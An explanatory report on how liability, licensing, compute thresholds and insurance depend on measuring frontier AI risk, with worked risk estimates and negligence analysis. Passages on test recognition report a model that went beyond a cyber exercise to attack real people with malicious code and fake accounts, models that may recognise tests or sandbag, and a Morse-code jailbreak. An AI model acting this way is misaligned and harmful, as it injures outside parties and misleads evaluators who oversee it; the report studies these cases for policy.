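# How liability, licensing, compute thresholds and insurance depend on measuring AI risk

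## What liability, licensing, compute thresholds and insurance each need to know about a model

Governments can try to control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) models by requiring tests, in which a developer or an outside examiner checks a model for dangerous abilities. They can also use liability (legal responsibility for harm), licensing (permission to build or release a model), compute thresholds (duties that begin above a set amount of computing power) or insurance. Advocates of these four "structural measures" often propose them as alternatives to required testing. Whether they are alternatives depends on how much a court, licensor, legislator or insurer has to know about a model for the measure to work.

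The models in question are foundation models, which developers train on very large data sets and people use for many purposes, from writing software to asking about symptoms. The most capable, called frontier models, come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harms range from a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Model risk means the combined probability and severity of each harm a model could contribute to.

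### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its result serves as evidence about risk. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red teaming, testers attack a model to find out how it fails. An uplift study compares how well people with and without the model perform a task, such as planning a biological attack. The difference is the uplift. Uplift matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

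*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 people, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. Capabilities are what the model can do when testers push it to do its best, and propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. Testers draw out a model's full capabilities through prompting, tools or extra training, a process known as elicitation. A tester who does this badly will report that the model lacks an ability it has. The paper also mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

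Measurement science is the set of methods that show whether a test measures the right thing, how repeatable it is and how large its error is. It is still young for AI, and Song and colleagues concluded that tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. Tests may also lack independence, because the competitive pressures that shape the models shape them too, as Gasser et al. (2026) point out in *AI's Measurement Trap*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but these are voluntary, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by OECD.AI.

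### How the four regimes work

Negligence is one of the two main forms of liability. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. An injured person who sues must show that the defendant failed to take such care and that this failure caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts look to precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice to decide what counts as reasonable care. In one of its examples, a company releases a system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company is plausibly liable if reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack.

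*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates the underlying comparison with a developer facing a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety program cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, a $50 million program cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million program cuts it to 0.1%. Multiplying probability by damage, the expected harm falls from $4 billion with no program to $2 billion, $1 billion and $200 million. Even the most expensive program is well worth its cost to society, and a court that had these figures could find the developer careless for choosing a cheaper one, though in a real case the percentages would be the hardest figures to establish.

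Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. The rule traditionally covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would extend it to frontier developers whose systems cause catastrophes. The court would not have to compare precautions, though the victim would still have to prove causation. The company would still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and that decision depends partly on its assets. Ramakrishnan's imaginary developer can lose at most the $5 billion it owns. By his figures, its expected loss is $100 million with no safety program and $50 million with the $10 million program. The $50 million program would reduce that loss by only another $25 million,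 so the developer buys only the $10 million program.

Licensing requires a company to get permission before it develops or deploys certain systems, much as a drug company must win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine. Private bodies can also grant this permission. Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", which Weil (2026) describes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state sets the safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify that developers meet them.

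A compute threshold sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Duties such as disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting apply above the threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 operations. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to test a model to classify it. But setting the threshold requires some idea of how risk rises with compute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want legislators to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. A threshold can also be based on a test. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, the US government's Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of cyber capability.

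A liability insurer takes a premium and pays the damages its policyholder turns out to owe. The core of the premium is the expected loss, the sum over all possible claims of probability times size:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $500 million claim adds $500,000 to the premium. An insurer that cannot tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred does not know whether to add $500,000 or $5 million. It also has to account for accumulation risk, the chance that one flaw in a widely used model produces claims from many policyholders at once. Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft of the California report, objected that insurance alone will probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, since a company that is not liable for harm has little to insure.

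The table sets out what each regime demands. It splits liability in two, because negligence and strict liability need different facts.

| Regime | What someone has to know | When | How precisely | Who loses if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The probability and size of the harm with and without the missing precaution, and whether the precaution would have prevented this injury | After harm, looking back at what the developer could have known | Roughly: enough to say that the precaution was worth its cost and that its absence more likely than not caused the injury | The injured person, who carries the burden of proof; sometimes a careful developer facing a jury that guesses |
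| Strict liability | In court, whether the model caused the harm and how large the harm was; inside the company, its own expected loss | After harm for the court, before release for the company | More likely than not on causation; the court needs no probability of harm | Victims who cannot trace their injury to a model; the public, if the company underrates the danger |
| Licensing | Whether the risk the model adds, with its safeguards in place, is acceptable | Before training or release | Enough to place the model on one side of a line, so more finely for models close to it | The public if a dangerous model passes; the developer and its customers if a safe one fails |
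| Compute threshold | How risk varies with training compute across models in general | Before harm, when legislators set or revise the line | Coarsely: the ranking must be right for most models | Developers of large, harmless models; people exposed to small, dangerous ones |
| Liability insurance | The probability and size of claims, and how likely they are to arrive together | Before harm, at every renewal | As a sum of money, with an error the insurer's capital can absorb | The insurer if the price is too low; the policyholder if it is too high or no one offers cover |

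A court applying strict liability needs the least information about risk, and an insurer needs the most. Because these needs differ, a single conclusion about "structural measures" is unlikely to hold for liability, licensing, compute thresholds and insurance alike.

### The complementarity argument

The claim that structural measures cannot stand in for evaluations runs as follows.

1. Each structural measure attaches a consequence (damages, a refusal, a duty, a premium) to how risky a model is, or to how carefully its developer handled the risk.
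2. To attach the consequence to the right developer, somebody has to estimate that risk or find a reliable stand-in for it.
3. Frontier models are too new, and change too quickly, for records of past harm to supply the estimate. It has to come largely from evaluations.
4. If the evaluations are not credible, the consequences fall on the wrong developers or in the wrong amounts.
5. Therefore structural measures cannot replace evaluations, because they need credible measurements of model risk to work.

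The second premise fits strict liability poorly, because the court in those cases looks at a harm that has already happened. The third premise has exceptions. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes a version of this argument against insurance, but accepts that insurers may well build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which are frequent enough to model and hard to hide. Its doubts concern harms from generative models and AI agents, where outsiders may never learn that a model played a part.

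How strong the conclusion is depends on what "work" means. The strong reading is that a regime without credible measurement does not function at all, and the weak reading is that it functions, but more crudely or wastefully. For example, a licensor who cannot measure a model's risk can still impose conditions strict enough for the worst plausible case, but some useful models will then arrive late or never. Song and colleagues have something like the weak reading in mind when they write that better measurement would reduce "the need for large safety margins".

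Schwarcz and Wolff's main evidence, the history of cyber insurance, can support either reading. Insurers had no good way to measure how well clients protected themselves, so they mostly based premiums on revenue or industry. The market survived and insurers paid claims, which fits the weak reading. But clients who invested in security often got no discount for it, and Schwarcz and Wolff judge that insurers did little to reduce the underlying risk. If the goal is for insurance to make AI safer as well as compensate victims, this is closer to the strong reading.

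### Two rival views

A rival view, the ignorance argument, is that structural measures are valuable because they work even when nobody knows the risk. Its clearest advocate, Weil (2025), argues in *The case for AI liability* that rules written in advance require some agreement on how dangerous AI is, which doesn't exist. Liability doesn't require it, on his view, because it scales with the injuries that occur, so developers pay a great deal if the pessimists are right and little if the optimists are. *The Economics of Strict Liability* attributes an older version of the argument to the economist Mario Rizzo, in which strict liability lets courts avoid questions about foreseeability and social cost that they lack the information to answer.

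Weil's example is an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims must name a precaution that would have prevented this, which may be impossible. Under Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, they would need to show that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they succeeded, the developer would pay, and the court would not estimate how likely the episode was.

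Weil's argument does not apply to all four regimes, and he does not claim that it does. He concedes that an approval system depends on regulators who can tell acceptable from unacceptable risks, which is the complementarity argument's second premise as applied to licensing. A compute threshold fits his reasoning better, since an official can apply it without knowing what the model can do. Even for liability, he grants in comments with Arnold, published by the Institute for Law & AI, that more transparency from developers would make it more efficient. He thus comes close to accepting the weak reading while rejecting the strong one.

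The other rival view, the incentive argument, is that the regimes need measurements but will also produce them, by making ignorance expensive. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, gave it a formal basis. In his model, which leaves insurance out, a strictly liable party acquires the socially right amount of information about the dangers it creates, because it bears the whole loss and so gains as much from the information as society does. For AI, Weil would make liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. There are signs that a market is responding. Several start-ups are competing to help insurers price AI risk, according to a post for the Institute for Law & AI by an employee of one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. On this view, the regimes should come first, and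 good measurements will follow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the related point that, in regulation generally, requiring too much evidence before acting can make the evidence itself harder to gather.

Lawsuits produce information too. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence claims give plaintiffs a reason to investigate a company's internal decisions, and cites a complaint by the family of a teenager who died, which alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But he also thinks liability can discourage some companies from testing, because thorough testing creates a record that plaintiffs can use to show the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

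Insurers can avoid measuring AI risk by declining to cover it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Compulsory cover would require developers to find an insurer, but it would not by itself require any insurer to sell. So even if ignorance is expensive, the incentive argument holds only if measuring the risk costs the party who would do it less than refusing to test or withdrawing from the market.

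## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A test of an AI model yields a score, such as 6 successes in 10 attempts. A licensor or an insurer can't tell from the score alone how large the risk is. To estimate it, somebody has to build a risk model, which is an account of how a harm comes about, with a number attached to each part.

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of an accident by breaking it into smaller events, such as a loss of coolant, estimating the probability of each and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why this approach transfers poorly to AI. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended settings. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modeling from developers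 of the most advanced models without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on what the state of the art is.

One detailed proposal comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose harm scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
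3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI models.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. In practice these are mostly benchmarks, because they are cheap and work for many models.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of yearly harm.

The output is a statement of the form "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year", which an insurer could use directly.

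### A worked example

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to cybercrime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and added a step for how the developer releases the model. They calculated an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They stress that most of the inputs are their own guesses, and they offer the result as an illustration.

In one scenario from Anterola and colleagues, a criminal group takes over a large company's network and demands a ransom. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in all. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, and divided this among ten kinds of attack using numbers that add up to the total, so the 50,000 is not a count of actual attempts.

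For the test, they used a cyber range, which is a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, so they set the chance that an AI-assisted attempt succeeds at 0.60. They also assumed that AI brings 10% more attempts, or 5,000. The extra harm is then

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

This figure assumes that anyone can use the model through a public service. For other kinds of release, it is multiplied by an exposure factor. If the developer publishes the model's weights, which lets anyone copy the model and remove its safeguards, the factor is 2 and the harm is $24 billion. Filters against misuse lower the factor to 0.55 and the harm to $6.6 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers lowers them to 0.009 and $108 million.

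| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Chosen so that ten kinds of attack add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 10% | The authors' judgment |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 0.60 | 6 completions in 10 test runs |
| Damage per success | $4 million | The authors' judgment |
| Exposure factor | 0.009 to 2 | The authors' judgment, with public access set at 1 |

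Only one row comes from testing the model. The exposure factor affects the estimate most, changing it more than 200-fold, but nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require data on how often false identities pass a developer's checks and how often users get around its filters, among other things. Anterola and colleagues therefore call these factors targets for an audit.

The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year under public access. The outside estimate of cybercrime has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion for this total. That range leaves out the uncertainty in all the other rows, because Anterola and colleagues did not run the simulation in step 6. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders.

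Most of the total has little to do with the test. By their figures, a model that never completed the cyber range would still add $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes. They are most confident in a modest conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. But the extra harm falls to about $0.5 billion if one counts only the two kinds of attack for which the test provides evidence, takes the low end of the cybercrime estimate and uses a less favorable success rate that they also report, 0.084. Even the modest conclusion therefore depends on inputs that did not come from any test.

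Step 5 is meant to replace such guesses with structured expert judgment. For each quantity, Murray and colleagues show experts about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. For each task they ask, in effect, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of an attack if this were the hardest task its model could solve. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. They can spend up to a month of part-time work on one risk model. In the cyber application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts did this for one scenario, and language models replaced the experts for the other scenarios.

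Some evidence suggests that such judgments respond to facts. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 baseline probabilities they sent to a reviewer, he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and he worked in a field with decades of incident data.

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues could not observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success, so they declined to give a figure. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but there have been too few attacks to check the estimates against.

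### Whether the score means what the estimate needs

A test is valid for a purpose if it measures what that purpose requires. The rate of 0.084 shows how much can turn on this. Anterola and colleagues got it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which they took from the expert study:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

This is supposed to be the same quantity as the 0.60 from the cyber range, but it is seven times smaller. Using it would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. Neither the cyber range figure nor the experts' figure fits the scenario well. The cyber range gives the model a fixed way into the network, whereas a real attacker has to find one, and the experts were thinking about ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

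Similar gaps appear in ordinary work, where checking is easier. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two models' predecessors had tied at 65% on Epoch's work tasks a month earlier. They point out that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

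These tasks come from one employer and none of them is dangerous, so the 17 points don't carry over to cyberattacks. But a risk model that used the index score as its input would have given both models the same chance of success and been wrong about at least one of them.

A single index can also hide the ability that matters for a given harm. Lee splits Epoch's index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lost on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone estimating the risk of cyberattacks would probably care more about the software score.

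### Repeatability and elicitation

With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for 6 successes is about 26% to 88%, so sampling error alone could put the $12 billion estimate anywhere from $5 billion to $18 billion. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview on the same range found 3 completions in 10 runs, which would give an estimate of $6 billion. The two results are compatible, since a model that succeeds about half the time could easily produce both. Sampling error is at least easy to quantify, and more runs would reduce it.

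The effect of weak elicitation is harder to quantify. On the cyber range, raising the amount of text models could read and write from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved results by up to 59%, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of a plateau. The 0.60 therefore applies to a budget of 100 million tokens, and a criminal with more money could do better. Errors of this kind always make the estimate too low, and repeating the test with the same budget won't reveal them.

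### Models that recognize tests

A test can reveal a model's propensities only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A recent incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, shows how hard this is to establish.

The institute had given Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it.

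In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a study in which it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have mispredicted the model's behavior.

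Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included remarks about being in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the lower attack rate. The lower rate should carry over to real use if training explains it, but it may exist only in tests if recognition does. In that case, running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

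A model that recognizes a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility about Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological work. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied participants' scores by 1.97, just short of Anthropic's warning line of 2.0, and testers then judged its successor, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, it may have held back, or the difference may be noise, since the samples were small.

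### Rare failures

Some failures would be so harmful that even a very low rate matters, and tests are badly suited to showing that a rate is very low. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

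The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the model could still fail as often as 1 time in 1,000. If people use it a million times a day, that could mean up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 3 million clean runs, and lowering it to one failure a year takes about 1.1 billion.

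The calculation also needs several assumptions, and when they fail the true bound is usually worse.

- **The trials are independent.** If the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of 30 prompts, and the model nearly always responds to a prompt in the same way, testers have in effect run 30 trials. The bound is then about 1 in 10.
- **The trials resemble real use.** Attackers look for the inputs that make a model fail. Random testing would almost never have found the system that gave bomb-making instructions in response to Morse code, but anyone who knew the trick could repeat it at will.
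- **The testers notice every failure.** If they miss half of them, the bound doubles.
- **The model in use is the model in the test.** The developer must not have changed it, and it must not behave better when it recognizes a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss rare events. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing 4 by 481 million would not give a valid failure rate, because the wider scan included many tests unrelated to hacking, and transcripts in which Claude had no internet access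 don't show what it would have done with it.

### Harm per use or harm per year

Even a well-measured probability can mislead if nobody specifies the event it refers to. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that this probability could refer to harm in a single interaction or at some point during a year.

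The difference is large. Suppose one interaction in a billion causes a serious harm, and people use the system a million times a day. The chance of at least one such harm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)³⁶⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 31%

A provider could truthfully report either "one in a billion" or "31%". Gasiola and colleagues worry that providers will choose whichever figure suits them, which they call risk hacking. The Act makes this possible by letting providers in listed high-risk areas avoid the high-risk classification if they judge that their own system poses no significant risk.

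Another loophole is to treat a harm that has never occurred as having a probability of zero, which rewards providers for collecting as little data as possible. Requiring the 95% upper bound would reverse the incentive, since 30 trials without the harm would give a bound of about 10% and 3,000 would lower it to 0.1%. It would also burden small companies, which can least afford large tests. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice of interpretation visible.

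### How developers estimate risk now

Few developers commit to anything like the full chain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and tying measurements to that level. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach only 39% in this area, the lowest such maximum among the four areas scored. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many policies rely on words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

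The scores need some discounting. Several of the scorers also wrote the six-step method, so their criteria unsurprisingly reward risk modeling. They also scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes the models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation that they may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

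The evaluation group METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each stronger model, so an insurer or licensor who accepted it would have to revisit it often. The review was also light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

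METR had much more access for its November review of a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Reviewers can thus agree on the general level of risk and still be unsure whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, which is what a licensor has to decide.

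Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the expected harm from automated research, because it has no precedent. They propose tracking the pace of progress instead, and acting if a company's benchmark scores rise at five times the past trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview was at about 2.7 times the trend. Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation, but it doesn't estimate how much harm faster progress might cause.

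### What tests establish well

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model takes over a simulated network even once, it can do so, at least under those conditions. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule based on this asymmetry. It would require extra safeguards as soon as the confidence interval for a model's completion rate on the cyber range lies above zero. With the kind of interval they use, a single success is enough to trigger the rule. Applying it doesn't require estimating damage, attempts or exposure. The rule will miss some capable models, but any model it flags can complete the attack.

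Tests also compare models well when the conditions stay the same. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps on the cyber range, Opus 4.6 completed 16 and Mythos Preview 22. These models came out between November 2025 and April 2026. The ability was growing quickly, whatever the right figure for real attacks is. Tests can also detect bad behavior when it is common. Nine bad runs in 43 are enough to show that the problem is real in that setting.

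A company or a regulator can act on findings like these without putting a dollar figure on the risk. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range in 2 of 10 runs in April 2026, OpenAI placed the model in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards, as its policy required. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so it required no action when Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs.

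## Judging whether a developer took reasonable care

A company's response to a test result can become evidence years later if its model injures someone and the victim sues. In the United States, the victim would most likely sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for wrongs other than breaches of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers. Stricter rules might apply if a model counts as a product, but state courts have not settled whether it does.

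The victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a kind courts compensate. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the standard of proof is a probability above 50%.

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which researchers at a company ask a new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm gets out through a flaw in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does a great deal of property damage.

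### Duty and foreseeability

Courts hold that nearly everyone has a duty to take care not to cause physical injury or property damage, and most defendants don't dispute it. Establishing a duty is harder when the harm is only financial or emotional. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer because the company was careless. Under existing law the customer has no negligence claim, however strong the evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

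Test results first matter in deciding whether harm was foreseeable, and there they mostly help the victim. The company need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. Researchers who asked for a worm can hardly claim that they did not foresee one. Companies have made similar admissions. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could do so. After that, it would struggle to argue that this kind of misuse was unforeseeable.

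A victim can often use public warnings from AI researchers, including those at the companies, instead of test results to show that a harm was foreseeable. The harm has to be a recognized possibility, but nobody has to quantify the risk. A developer is also unlikely to succeed by arguing that its model's behavior was impossible to predict. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had tried this defense and found none. The defendants argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

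### The precaution not taken

The dispute then turns to what the company should have done differently. The usual way to analyze this is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. If B is the cost (or burden) of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss, a defendant is careless when it omits a precaution for which B is less than P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is more accurate to count only the part of the risk that the precaution removes:

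B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

In an invented example, a developer could have spent $20 million on better isolation and monitoring of its tests, and an escape would do $10 billion of damage. The precaution costs 0.2% as much as the damage, so reasonable care requires it only if it cuts the probability of an escape by more than 0.2 percentage points. The victim's expert estimates a cut of 0.5 points, which makes the precaution worth $50 million. The company's expert estimates 0.05 points, which makes it worth $5 million. The verdict depends on which estimate the jury accepts, and the jury has no good way to choose between them.

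A gap of that size would not be surprising, since two figures for the same chance of success differed sevenfold in the cybercrime estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. More testing might not close the gap, because nobody can release a model thousands of times with and without a precaution and compare how often catastrophes follow.

But suppose the missing precaution was a $200,000 check that the test network had no route to the internet. The threshold falls to 0.002 percentage points. Both experts' estimates would be well above that, even if they were ten times lower. Poor measurement therefore matters much less when a precaution is cheap and the possible loss is huge. It matters most for expensive precautions, such as delaying a release by six months or canceling it. A court then also has to consider the benefits that people would lose, which can be just as uncertain. For example, Ramakrishnan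 regards it as an open empirical question whether a model that finds software flaws would help defenders more than attackers.

Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In practice they can compare the company's conduct with an existing standard, and may never need to estimate a probability.

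### What courts use instead of a risk estimate

Industry custom is the most familiar standard of this kind. If other developers disconnect their test networks from the internet and the defendant didn't, a court will usually treat that as strong evidence of carelessness. Following custom helps a defendant but is not a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. Still, a developer doesn't have to adopt research so new that few others use it.

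Violating a safety statute can be even stronger evidence of breach, and in some cases it settles the question. California and New York now require large developers to adopt and publish protocols against catastrophic harm. A plaintiff would have an easy argument against a developer without one. The statutes help the plaintiff less if the protocol is vague, because a court would still have to decide whether the developer did enough.

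A plaintiff can also hold a company to its own plans. In the lawsuit over the teenager's death, the family alleges that OpenAI cut its planned safety evaluation short to launch a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. If the family proves this, a jury could find OpenAI careless without knowing how many weeks of testing would have been enough. But such evidence is easier to find against a company that makes detailed plans than against one that makes none.

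Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer that it did "thorough testing" before release and that the model passed. A jury weighing that defense would need to know whether the tests could have detected the behavior at issue, which is the validity problem again. Jurors would depend on expert witnesses, whom plaintiffs may find hard to recruit. Many people at the leading independent testing organizations used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. The organizations also rely on the developers for access to models.

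### Choi's doubt about settled practice

All these substitutes work better when a field broadly agrees on what good practice is. Choi doubts that AI has reached that point. Software engineers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable development, with little evidence that one approach is safer than another, and the same could happen in AI. He cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". When developers disagree about how much risk to accept, a jury can choose for them, but it is badly placed to resolve their disagreements about how to measure the risk.

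Choi suggests courts could treat AI developers more like doctors. A doctor who follows a recognized school of practice has usually taken enough care, even if doctors of another school strongly disagree. Courts could still punish conduct that nobody in the field would defend, and he recommends compiling lists of the worst practices, like those in cybersecurity. This approach would spare courts from estimating risk, but it would also let a handful of companies set the standard by which courts judge them. That standard could be low, because the companies' published safety policies score poorly on risk analysis.

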